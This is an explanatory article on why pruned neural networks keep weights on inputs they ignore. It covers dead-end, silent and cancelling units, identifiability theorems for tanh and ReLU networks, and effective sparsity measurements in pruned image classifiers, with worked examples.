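# Weights on irrelevant inputs in sparse neural networks, and how to tell which surviving connections matter

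## What pruning leaves behind and what it means for an input to be irrelevant

An artificial neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, its inputs, into a prediction. Training adjusts other numbers in the function, called weights, step by step until the predictions come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Pruning, or sparsification, sets some of the weights to exactly zero, either through a penalty during training or by removal afterwards. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) estimate that this can make a model 10 to 100 times smaller without significant loss of accuracy. In *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2025) reached 97% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with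 only 935 weights.

A pruned network can be small enough to draw as a diagram, with one line for each surviving connection, meaning each weight that is not zero. These lines do not reliably show which inputs matter, even when the network predicts well. In *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics*, Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues (2022) trained 100 sparse networks on data from a simulated aluminium smelting cell with known equations. One output was the rate at which the solid ledge along the side of the cell gains or loses mass. All 100 networks kept connections from the cell wall temperature and the feed of alumina, the raw material, though neither appears in the equation for that rate. The sparse networks still generalised better from small training sets than dense ones did.

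A connection can survive pruning for more than one reason even if its input plays no part in determining the correct answer. The network may use the input as a proxy for something else, or the connection may be idle, meaning that its effect never reaches the output. Idle connections are possible because many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the presence or size of a weight doesn't necessarily show what the network uses.

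### How a small network computes

Hidden units sit between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total z through an activation function. The two activation functions that matter most here are ReLU and tanh. ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh (hyperbolic tangent) is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin.

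Take a hidden unit with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 1 and 3 the total is 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. A ReLU unit then returns 0, and a tanh unit about −0.46. For the inputs 3 and 1 the total is 5.5, which ReLU passes on unchanged and tanh squashes to almost exactly 1. The output of the whole network is another weighted sum, this time of what the hidden units return:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c

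Here σ is the activation function, w₁ is the list of weights entering the first hidden unit, b₁ is its bias, a₁ is the weight leaving it, and c is a final constant. Deeper networks stack several layers of hidden units. At any depth, an input can influence the output only through an unbroken chain of surviving connections between the two, which Høyheim and colleagues call an active path.

### Two routes to a sparse network

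Magnitude pruning is the simpler method. A programmer trains the network, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, and usually trains the remaining weights a little longer so that they can adjust. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so even a modest cut-off removes most of them. Hoefler and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and a cut-off of 0.17. They describe the method as one of the simplest and most effective. It uses no data to select which weights to remove, so a small weight is removed however large the signal that passes through it.

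The other route builds the preference for zeros into training. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error alone. With an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, it minimises

prediction error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where w₁ to wₙ now stand for the individual weights and λ is a number that the programmer chooses. Every weight costs λ times its absolute size, so it pays to keep a weight only if the weight reduces the error by more than that. The pull towards zero is as strong on a small weight as on a large one, and weights that contribute little therefore shrink until almost nothing is left of them.

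Hoefler and colleagues and Lundby and colleagues both report that the L1 penalty usually leaves weights very small instead of exactly zero, so a magnitude cut-off must then remove them. Høyheim and colleagues set this cut-off at 0.005 for the L1 network in their comparisons. Which inputs appear connected in the final diagram is therefore partly a human choice. At that cut-off, the diagram shows a line for an input whose largest weight is 0.006 but not for one whose largest weight is 0.004.

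In their usual form, both methods also treat each weight separately, but a reader of the diagram wants to know which inputs matter. Dinh and Ho (2020) point out in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* that the lasso drops an input only if all of its connections shrink to zero together, which the penalty does not specifically encourage. If the first hidden layer has 50 units, each input starts with 50 connections and stays in the diagram if even one survives. A variant called group lasso addresses this by penalising all of an input's outgoing weights as one group.

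### Unused, irrelevant and redundant inputs

"This input does not matter" can mean three different things. To see how they differ, suppose a post office charges only by the weight on its counter scale. Someone trains a network to predict the postage from three inputs: the counter scale's reading, the reading from the sender's kitchen scale, and the colour of the wrapping paper, coded as a number.

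An input is *unused* by a network if changing its value while holding the other inputs fixed never changes the output, whatever values the other inputs have. Dinh and Ho call such an input "non-significant". For example, if the network predicts the same postage for a red parcel as for a blue one at every pair of scale readings, it does not use colour.

An input is *irrelevant* if it plays no part in the process that generated the target. At the post office, colour is irrelevant, and so is the kitchen scale, since the clerk never sees it. Irrelevance depends on how the post office works, and the network is only a model of that, so inspecting the network alone cannot show whether an input is irrelevant.

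An input is *redundant* if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known, meaning that the target is independent of the input given all the others. Redundancy therefore depends on which other inputs are available. The kitchen reading predicts the postage quite well on its own, but it adds nothing once the counter reading is known. Without the counter reading, the kitchen reading becomes useful for prediction, though it is still irrelevant to the clerk. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the same case in symbols, where the target equals X₁ and X₂ is X₁ plus a little noise. Statisticians call the link between X₂ and the target, taken alone, a marginal association, and what remains of it once X₁ is known a conditional association. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for measuring input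 importance, notes that conditional association is substantially harder to estimate.

A network might average the readings from the two scales. It would then use the kitchen scale, which is both irrelevant and redundant, but its predictions would hardly be worse if that scale were accurate. A diagram of the network would correctly include a connection from the kitchen scale, even though the post office doesn't use that scale to set the price. Another network might use only the kitchen scale, and its diagram would then omit the one input that sets the price.

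Even the best possible predictor can leave out an input that matters. Ewald and colleagues construct a target whose average depends on one input and whose spread depends on another. Training on squared error rewards a network for predicting the average, so the ideal network ignores the input that governs the spread, although that input is neither irrelevant nor redundant. They also show that checking inputs one by one can miss inputs that matter. Their example works like a light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, even though the two positions together determine it.

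Published papers use "irrelevant" in different senses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) applies it to inputs that the model does not use. *Relevant based structure learning for feature selection* (2016) reserves it for inputs unrelated to the target, and calls inputs "weakly relevant" if the others also supply their information. The kitchen scale would be weakly relevant by the 2016 definition, and would not be irrelevant by the 2020 definition if the network uses it. The 2020 paper mainly argues that an explanation can aim to reflect either the behaviour of a particular model or the correlations in the data, and that the analyst has to decide which is wanted. Anyone interpreting a pruned network has to make the same decision.

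Under favourable conditions, the three senses apply to the same inputs. Dinh and Ho assume that the target is a function the network can represent plus random noise, and that the inputs vary freely enough to rule out perfect correlation between them. For a wide class of networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, they prove that any network with the lowest possible expected error must then equal the true function everywhere, and so use exactly the inputs that the data-generating process uses. Training on a finite set of examples does not fully reach that minimum, and when two inputs are closely correlated, a network that uses the wrong one has almost the same error as a network that uses the right one. Even if training did reach the minimum and the network computed the right function, its weights could still be misleading.

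### Why the function does not fix the weights

The weights of a network are identifiable if the function it computes determines them, that is, if no other set of weights gives the same output for every input. Neural networks generally fail this condition, and the simplest reason is that hidden units can trade places. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 tanh(2x₁) + 5 tanh(x₂)

The first hidden unit receives x₁ with weight 2, and the network multiplies its result by 3. The second receives x₂ with weight 1, and the network multiplies its result by 5, then adds the two products. Swapping the two units together with all their weights leaves the sum the same for every input, because the order of addition makes no difference, but it changes the weight from x₁ to the first hidden unit from 2 to 0. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such transformations, opens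 with this example. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which give the same function.

Swapping hidden units does not change which inputs have connections, since each input keeps its weights and they only end at different units. Doubling the weights and bias that enter a ReLU unit and halving the weights that leave it also preserves the function, so the function does not determine the size of any single weight. If every weight leaving a hidden unit is zero, the weights entering it can take any value without changing the output, so a network can keep connections from an input that it does not use.

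### Why people read the surviving connections anyway

Structural reading means inferring what a network uses from which connections survive, or from how large they are. A biologist who trains a network to predict one gene's activity from that of others would like to identify the regulating genes from its connections. An engineer would like to recover the variables in a physical law. Lundby and colleagues wanted sparse networks for the smelting cell partly so that people who know the process could check them. Researchers who study the insides of AI models look for circuits, small groups of units and connections that carry out one task. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of that field, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) observe that sparse weights make the relationships between units much simpler to analyse. They also mention the hope of learning something new about a subject from a network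 that has mastered it, which is called "microscope AI".

The evidence that sparsity makes networks easier to interpret is mixed. According to Hoefler and colleagues, researchers in the late 1980s found that pruning made networks with tens to hundreds of weights easier to interpret, but it was not yet known whether the same would hold for models with millions or billions. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) counted the units in ResNet-50 that responded to concepts a person would recognise. Magnitude pruning did not raise the count, and lowered it only once accuracy had begun to fall. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports more encouraging results for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In models trained to be sparse, the circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable quality.

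These two results are compatible, since a circuit can have few parts without each part having an obvious meaning. The transformer study also used ablation, which means removing or fixing part of a network and measuring what changes. Removing only the few units in a circuit made performance on the task collapse. This is direct evidence that the network uses those units, which the presence of connections alone would not provide.

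Inferring a system's structure from the surviving connections can include irrelevant inputs or miss relevant ones, and both errors can occur with the smelting cell. A reader who took the connections at face value would conclude that the wall temperature and the alumina feed directly drive the growth of the side ledge, which they do not. The same reader would probably have dismissed the ledge temperature as irrelevant, because only 22 of the 100 networks kept it, even though it appears in the true equation. Lundby and colleagues suggest that the wall temperature, which is highly correlated with the ledge temperature, may have taken its place. Because the 100 networks started from different random weights, their agreement on the wall temperature might have looked like confirmation.

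In medicine the two mistakes have different consequences. Ewald and colleagues imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers and a network that predicts a disease from them. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether a particular one has to be measured. If the doctor mistakes an idle connection for a real one, patients undergo a test that contributes nothing to the prediction. The network may also lack a connection to a biomarker that is involved in the disease, because it relies on a correlated one instead. If researchers take the missing connection as proof of irrelevance, they will stop studying that biomarker.

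## Networks worked by hand that keep weights on an input they ignore

Take a target that always equals the first input, so y = x₁ and every other input is irrelevant. Two ReLU units compute it exactly:

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

For x₁ = 0.6 the two units return 0.6 and 0, and for x₁ = −0.4 they return 0 and 0.4. Subtracting the second output from the first gives x₁ in both cases, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for any weighted sum z. This identity makes it easy to build larger networks that also fit y = x₁ without error but keep a connection from an irrelevant input. Training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in these examples unless stated otherwise.

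### Dead ends and silent units

Add a third unit that reads x₂ and give it an outgoing weight of zero:

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + 0 · ReLU(2x₂ + 1)

With x₁ = 0.6, the new unit returns 0.4 when x₂ = −0.3 and 2.8 when x₂ = 0.9. The network multiplies both values by zero, so the output is 0.6 either way. In a diagram of the network, a line would run from x₂ to a hidden unit, but no line would leave that unit. Magnitude pruning creates such a dead end whenever it removes all of a unit's outgoing weights because they are small but keeps a large incoming one.

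Further training doesn't remove the dead end. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. For a weight entering a unit, the gradient includes the unit's outgoing weight as a factor. Here the outgoing weight is zero, so the gradients of the incoming weights are zero too, and only a penalty on the weights can change them. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) deliberately adds dead ends to build networks that differ internally but compute the same function. Dead ends are easy to find by tracing the paths from each input to the output, which requires no data.

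Path tracing fails on a silent unit:

f = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 5)

Here an unbroken path with weights 1 and 3 leads from x₂ through a hidden unit to the output. But x₂ never exceeds 1 in the training data, so the unit's total never exceeds −4 and the unit returns 0 on every training example. At x₂ = 6 the unit returns 1, and the output for x₁ = 0.6 rises from 0.6 to 3.6. The network therefore ignores x₂ only over the training range. Whether the connection matters depends on whether x₂ could ever take a value like 6, for instance because of a faulty sensor.

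Removing a silent connection can change the unit's output, because deleting a weight has the same effect as feeding the unit a zero, and zero may lie outside the input's range. Suppose x₂ is a temperature between 10 and 12 and the unit computes ReLU(5 − x₂). The unit outputs 0 at all those temperatures, but without its weight on x₂ it outputs ReLU(5) = 5 for every example. Adding the deleted weight's usual contribution to the bias fixes this. With a typical temperature of 11, the unit becomes ReLU(5 − 11), which is still 0.

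Deeper in a network, a unit can output zero for every input. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, point out that a unit fed by a ReLU layer receives no negative numbers. A unit that computes ReLU(−h₁ − 2h₂ − 1) from two such values therefore always outputs zero, and small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output.

### Cancellation

Units can also be busy and still have no joint effect. Consider

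f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

All four units take x₂ as an input. The first pair adds up to x₁ + x₂ and the second pair subtracts x₂, which leaves x₁.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | −ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | −ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(−x₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |

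Unlike the network with the silent unit, this one ignores x₂ at every value, even far outside the training range. Yet all four of its connections from x₂ lie on active paths, and every unit switches on for some inputs.

Removing one connection at a time makes the weights on x₂ look necessary, even though the network ignores x₂. If the weight from x₂ to the first unit is set to zero, the output for x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.9 falls from 0.6 to −0.3. Removing any one of the other three x₂ connections also changes the output. Removing all four together leaves ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), which equals x₁, the correct output. Testing whether a network uses an input therefore requires varying the input itself or removing all its weights at once. Dinh and Ho prove that, in the deep networks they study, setting all of an input's weights to zero preserves the function if the output does not depend on that input.

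An L1 penalty during training can remove x₂'s cancelling weights. If all four shrink by the same factor, say from 1 to 0.5, the two pairs still cancel and the error stays at zero. The penalty shrinks all four at the same rate, so it can bring them to zero together without reducing accuracy. Magnitude pruning after training does not do this, because x₂'s weights are as large as those on x₁.

### Duplicate and constant inputs

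The remaining two mechanisms come from the data. Suppose a third input x₃ always equals x₁, as when someone records the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit and then standardises both columns. Every network of the form

f = c·x₁ + (1 − c)·x₃

fits the target perfectly. With c = 0.25 and both inputs at 0.6, the output is 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6. With c = 1 the network reads only x₁, and with c = 0 it reads only the copy.

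The L1 penalty on the two weights is |c| + |1 − c|. It equals 1 for every c from 0 to 1 and is larger outside that range (2 for c = 1.5), so it is the same for an even split, an uneven split and the two networks that use only one input. The squared penalty, c² + (1 − c)², is 1 at c = 0 and c = 1 but 0.5 at c = 0.5. It is smallest for an even split, so minimizing it keeps both connections.

Under an L1 penalty, the starting weights determine how the total weight is split between the two inputs. Because the inputs are identical, the error changes both weights equally, and so does the penalty while both weights are positive. The difference between them therefore stays constant. If they start at 0.2 and 0.1, they end near 0.55 and 0.45, and the difference of 0.1 comes only from the random initialization.

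A duplicate input differs from the other cases because the network may use it. With c = 0.25, a failed sensor that sets x₃ to zero would cut the output from 0.6 to 0.15. But the training data contain no example where x₁ and x₃ differ, so no test on those data can determine c. Near-duplicates are almost as hard to separate. If x₃ equals x₁ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an even split adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. This may be why the wall and ledge temperatures in the smelting cell traded places.

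A constant input carries no information at all. In a set of small images, a corner pixel may be black, with value 0, in every example. Call it x₄, and suppose the random starting weights include 0.3 and −0.3 on it:

f = ReLU(x₁ + 0.3x₄) − ReLU(−x₁ − 0.3x₄)

The gradient for a weight on x₄ contains x₄ as a factor. Since x₄ is 0 in every training example, the gradient is also 0, and the weights on x₄ keep their starting values. If the pixel is 1 in a later image, the output for x₁ = 0.6 becomes 0.9. If a pixel is always white instead, its weight works like a second bias, and the data determine only the sum of the weight and the bias.

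Many programmers train with weight decay, a squared penalty that shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate (the size of the training steps) times the decay setting. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight on the black pixel by 0.99995. After 10,000 steps the weight has fallen from 0.3 to 0.18, about 61% of its starting value, and reaching 1% would take about 92,000 steps. The squared penalty evens out the weights on duplicate inputs just as slowly, because the gap between them shrinks by the same factor. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.0005 subtracts a fixed 0.00005 per step, which brings the pixel's weight from 0.3 to about zero in 6,000 steps.

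### Sussmann's theorem

For one kind of network, mathematicians know exactly when weights can linger on an ignored input. The network has a single hidden layer of tanh units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ) + c

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann identified the ways in which a unit in such a network can be superfluous. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, set out his conditions. A network is irreducible if

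- every unit has at least one incoming weight that is not zero,
- every unit has an outgoing weight that is not zero, and
- no two units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same ones with every sign reversed.

A unit that breaks the first condition returns a constant, and one that breaks the second has no effect on the network's output. Two units that break the third can be replaced by one. The third condition includes reversed signs because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), which makes 3 tanh(2x₁) and −3 tanh(−2x₁) the same function.

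Sussmann's theorem states that if two irreducible networks compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden units and can differ only in the order of those units and in sign flips, each of which reverses the signs of all of one unit's weights and its bias. A network with ten hidden units has about 3.7 billion such variants. Apart from these changes, the function determines every weight. Sussmann also proved that irreducible networks are exactly the minimal ones, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function.

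Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, turns the conditions into a procedure that strips out superfluous units one after another. It works on a five-unit example like this:

f = 3 tanh(2x₁) + 0 · tanh(x₁ + 4x₂) + 1.5 tanh(0.5) + 2 tanh(x₂ + 1) + 2 tanh(−x₂ − 1)

The second unit can be removed because its output is unused. The third receives no input and returns a constant, so its contribution of about 0.69 moves into the final constant c. The last two have opposite incoming weights and biases, so they merge into one unit with outgoing weight 2 − 2 = 0, which can also be removed. The network reduces to 3 tanh(2x₁) + 0.69. Three of the five original units had weights on x₂, and none of the three was needed.

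This is no accident of the example. Suppose an irreducible network with n hidden units computes a function that ignores x₂.

1. Set all of x₂'s weights to zero. The new network gives the output that the old one gave at x₂ = 0. Since the function ignores x₂, that is the old output everywhere.
2. The new network also has n hidden units. The old one was minimal, so no network with fewer than n units computes this function. The new network is therefore minimal too, and hence irreducible.
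3. By uniqueness, the two networks differ only by the order of their units and by sign flips. Neither operation can turn a zero weight into a non-zero one. All the weights on x₂ are zero in the new network, so they were already zero in the old one.

Dinh and Ho (2020) prove this result in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* as a step towards a method for selecting inputs. It follows that if a tanh network with one hidden layer ignores x₂, any weights left on x₂ show that the network has more hidden units than its function needs.

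This argument applies only if the network's output does not depend on x₂ at all. Replacing the silent ReLU unit with tanh(x₂ − 5) + 1 breaks that condition. As x₂ goes from −1 to 1, this expression rises from 0.00001 to 0.0007, which hardly matters in practice but is enough that the theorem no longer applies. Bioli and colleagues partly address this gap. They prove that if networks with n hidden units come ever closer to the function of an irreducible network that also has n units, their weights stay bounded. It follows that if the limiting function does not depend on x₂, the weights on x₂ must shrink towards zero. The result does not specify how close the functions must be for those weights to be small, and it does not cover networks with spare units, such as one that uses tanh(x₂ − 5) in addition to the units it needs.

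A network with randomly drawn weights has zero probability of being reducible. However, Farrugia-Roberts notes that training does not pick weights at random and may well favour functions that fewer units could compute. Pruning makes reducible networks more likely still, because it sets weights to exactly zero and can cut off a unit's output altogether.

### Data that leave gaps

Sussmann's theorem compares networks over all possible inputs. Bioli and colleagues explain why it is enough for two tanh networks to agree on an open region, a set that contains every nearby combination of input values around each of its points. Tanh networks are analytic, meaning they are so smooth that their values on any open region determine them everywhere.

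If x₃ always equals x₁, the data lie on a diagonal line in the plane of the two inputs, so they do not fill an open region. The networks tanh(x₁), tanh(x₃) and tanh(0.3x₁ + 0.7x₃) agree at every point on that line but differ everywhere else. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₃ = 0, they return 0.54, 0 and 0.18. All three are irreducible, so the theorem correctly classes them as different functions, but the data cannot distinguish them. A constant input also keeps the data from filling an open region, because its value is the same in every example.

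Yes-or-no inputs leave gaps of another kind. Let x₂ be a switch with the value 0 or 1, and take the network

f = tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂ + 1) − 0.266 tanh(x₂) − 0.762

The terms with x₂ add up to zero, to three decimal places, at both settings of the switch. The network satisfies all of Sussmann's conditions and has weights of 1 on x₂, even though flipping the switch doesn't change the output. The output shifts only at impossible settings, such as 0.5, where it moves by 0.02. Two of the three hidden units are unnecessary for the data but necessary for the function on the whole plane, and the theorem is about that function. Dinh and Ho avoid such cases by assuming that the inputs have a positive probability density throughout an open region.

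### What carries over to ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network has a constant slope until a unit switches on or off, which creates a fold in the function. In a network with one hidden layer, these folds show why an ignored input can keep its weights. When a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a switches on, it adds a·w to the slope. If the unit has a nonzero weight on x₂, this changes the slope in the x₂ direction, so the output cannot be flat in x₂ on both sides of the fold.

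A unit with a nonzero weight on an ignored x₂ must therefore have no visible fold. This can happen in three ways: its outgoing weight is zero; its fold lies outside the range of the data, so the unit is always off or always on; or other units fold along the same line and cancel it. In the four-unit network, the first two units both switch where x₁ + x₂ = 0, one turning on as the other turns off, and the slope stays the same. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives the general rule for one hidden layer: the strength of a fold is the sum, over the units that share it, of each unit's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. For the first two units, this sum is √2 − √2 = 0. Units that are always on can also have weights on x₂ that cancel. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 5) − ReLU(x₂ + 5) equals x₁, because neither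 unit ever switches off.

Folds also make it possible to recover a network's weights from its outputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, query a network along random lines through the input space and look for points where the slope changes. The folds of first-layer units are straight, and their direction gives the incoming weights. Folds of later units bend where they cross those of earlier ones, and the angle of the bend gives the weight between the two units. In experiments on trained and untrained networks, this method recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, with very high accuracy. It cannot recover the order or scale of the units, because the network's function does not determine them.

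The method cannot find a weight that has no effect. Rolnick and Körding describe two connected units that are never on at the same time. For example, let a later unit compute

ReLU(ReLU(−x₂) + w · ReLU(x₂))

with w negative. At x₂ = −0.3 it returns 0.3, because the term with w is zero. At x₂ = 0.9 its total is 0.9w, which is negative, so it returns 0. Setting w to −0.01 or to −100 gives the same function, although a reader who went by size would take −100 for the strongest connection in the network.

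The function a deep ReLU network computes can determine its weights, apart from the order and scale of its units. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, prove that this happens for at least some weight settings whenever no layer is wider than the one before it and every hidden layer has at least two units. Grigsby and colleagues prove it for networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar need only two or more units in the input layer and each hidden layer. Because these results show only that such weight settings exist, they reveal little about a given pruned network. Phuong and Lampert also compare their network only with "general" ones, a class that excludes networks with units that exactly cancel each other or with the zero weights between hidden layers that pruning produces.

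Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often networks with random weights have hidden symmetries, which are ways to change the weights, other than reordering and rescaling, that leave the function unchanged. They drew 5,000 networks of each shape and counted the independent ways in which small weight changes could alter the output. A count at the theoretical maximum suggests that the network has no hidden symmetries.

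| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The percentages are the share of networks at the maximum, with the input as wide as the hidden layers. Because the counts are lower bounds, the true shares could be somewhat higher. The networks were untrained, and the authors leave open how the numbers change during training. Still, at six layers, nearly every network appeared to have some freedom in its weights before any pruning.

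Part of that freedom comes from the duplicate-input problem occurring among hidden units. Grigsby and colleagues show that different weights can give the same function when a hidden layer's possible outputs all lie on a line or plane within the larger space. For example, if x₁ is between −1 and 1, the units ReLU(x₁ + 2) and ReLU(x₁ + 3) are always on, and the second always returns 1 more than the first. A unit in the next layer can shift weight from one to the other and adjust its bias so that its output stays the same, even if the network's inputs are all independent. A later layer can also remove bends that earlier layers created in the function, so the weights that shaped those bends no longer affect it.

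The argument that leftover weights reveal excess units fails for deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct deep ReLU networks from which no unit can be removed but whose weights can vary without changing the function. This does not prove that such a network can keep weights on an ignored input, but it removes the uniqueness that the tanh argument relied on. Checking a deep network layer by layer does not establish uniqueness either. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) exhibits networks in which the function of each pair of neighbouring layers fixes its weights, but the function of the whole network does not. For tanh networks, the mathematician Charles Fefferman extended uniqueness to several layers in the 1990s under technical conditions, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) settled the question more generally. According to *Complete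 Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026), every symmetry of a tanh network comes from changes within single layers, whereas some symmetries of ReLU networks span three layers or more. That paper also gives a complete description of the ReLU case.

### Searching for an equivalent network that prunes well

If many networks compute the same function, a programmer need not prune the one that training happens to deliver. It may be better to move first, without raising the error, to an equivalent network with more weights at or near zero. The two networks for y = x₁ show how such a move can work. Blend them with a number t between 0 and 1:

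f = (1 − t)[ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)] + t[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)]

Both brackets equal x₁, so f = x₁ for every t. At t = 1 the output comes entirely from the four units that receive x₂, and the absolute values of all the weights add up to 12. As t falls to 0, the output weights shift to the two units that receive only x₁, and the total drops steadily to 10. The other four units then have output weights of zero, so their incoming weights can shrink to zero without changing f, which brings the total to 4. An L1 penalty decreases along this whole path, while the error stays at zero.

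Farrugia-Roberts proves that similar routes exist for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If a network has at least one superfluous unit, a path of straight segments connects it to every other network of the same size that computes the same function. If at least half the units are superfluous, seven segments are enough. An irreducible network, which has no superfluous units, has no such paths. Its equivalents are isolated points, so any small enough change to its weights changes the function.

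The same blend shows that equivalent networks can produce their output from entirely different units. The units used at t = 1 are not those used at t = 0, and the error stays constant along the path between them. The result of a search through equivalent networks therefore depends on the penalty that guides it as well as on the function. With duplicate inputs, the search can remove the wrong one. Starting from an even split between x₁ and its copy x₃, moving to either c = 1 or c = 0 preserves the fit on the training data, leaves the L1 penalty at 1, and allows one input to be removed. At c = 0, that input is x₁, which generates y.

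## Connections that lead nowhere in pruned image classifiers

An image classifier can have millions of weights, too many to trace paths by eye as one can in a network with a handful of hidden units. Heavy pruning can leave most of its surviving connections on no path from input to output. *Connectivity Matters* (Vysogorets and Kempe, 2021) measures how often this happens. It distinguishes *direct sparsity*, the share of weights that pruning has removed, from *effective sparsity*, which also counts as removed any surviving weights that lie on no such path. The compression rate is the original number of connections divided by the number left. In the paper's illustration, pruning removes 11 of 21 connections, and 5 of the 10 survivors attach to units that have lost their link to the input or the output. Direct compression is 21/10 = 2.1, and effective compression is 21/5 = 4.2.

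### Finding the dead connections

Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, set out a step-by-step procedure for tracing the paths:

1. Mark every input. Then go through the layers in order and mark each unit that receives a surviving connection from something already marked.
2. Start again from the outputs with a second kind of mark. Go backwards and mark each unit that sends a surviving connection to something with this mark.
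3. Keep a connection only if the forward pass marked its start and the backward pass marked its end.

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a first hidden layer with units A and B, a second with units C, D and E, and one output, y. It has 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 connections before pruning and six after.

| Surviving connection | Can an input reach its start? | Does its end lead to the output? | Keep it? |
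|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → A | yes | yes | yes |
| A → C | yes | yes | yes |
| C → y | yes | yes | yes |
| x₂ → B | yes | no | no |
| B → D | yes | no | no |
| E → y | no | yes | no |

Direct sparsity is 7/13, or 54%, and effective sparsity is 10/13, or 77%. Unit B looks intact on its own because it has both an incoming and an outgoing connection. One must follow the chain to D, which has no outgoing connection, to find that x₂ cannot affect the output.

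Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, had already used a shortcut that runs on ordinary training software. They set every surviving weight to 1, fed in an input of all ones, summed the outputs and computed the gradient for each weight. Each gradient is the signal arriving at the connection multiplied by the effect of its far end on the summed output. The inputs and surviving weights are all positive, so nothing cancels and no connected ReLU unit switches off. If the biases are zero, a gradient of zero means that the connection lies on no complete path from input to output. The gradient is zero for both B → D, which has a signal of 1 and an effect of 0, and E → y, which has a signal of 0 and an effect of 1.

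If a unit like E has a bias, it can make a constant contribution to the output y even though it receives nothing. Anyone who deletes E → y must then add that contribution to the output's bias.

### How many surviving connections are dead

Vysogorets and Kempe pruned seven image classifiers, including LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network for MNIST digits. They also pruned ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. They compared random pruning with seven other methods, including LAMP, a form of magnitude pruning that adjusts how much it removes from each layer. LAMP's effective compression reached ten times its direct compression across the architectures, and at that point at least nine in ten surviving connections did nothing. The gap was usually smaller. For each setting, the published curves show only the three of five random seeds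 whose networks stayed connected longest.

Random pruning can leave most of the surviving connections off any complete path from input to output. LeNet-300-100 has 784 inputs, one per pixel, followed by hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and 10 outputs, which makes 266,200 weights. If random pruning removes 99% of the weights in every layer, only 10 connections to the outputs survive, so about 90 of the 100 units in the last hidden layer have no connection to an output. Of the 300 surviving connections between the hidden layers, about 29 lead to the remaining units. Those 29 come from about 27 units in the first hidden layer, which receive about 215 of the 2,352 surviving pixel connections. Roughly 250 of the 2,662 surviving connections therefore lie on complete paths, an effective compression of about 1,000 times. Vysogorets and Kempe's experiment gave the same figure.

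A diagram of such a network would be misleading, because about 745 of the 784 input pixels would have at least one connection but only about 190 would have a path to an output.

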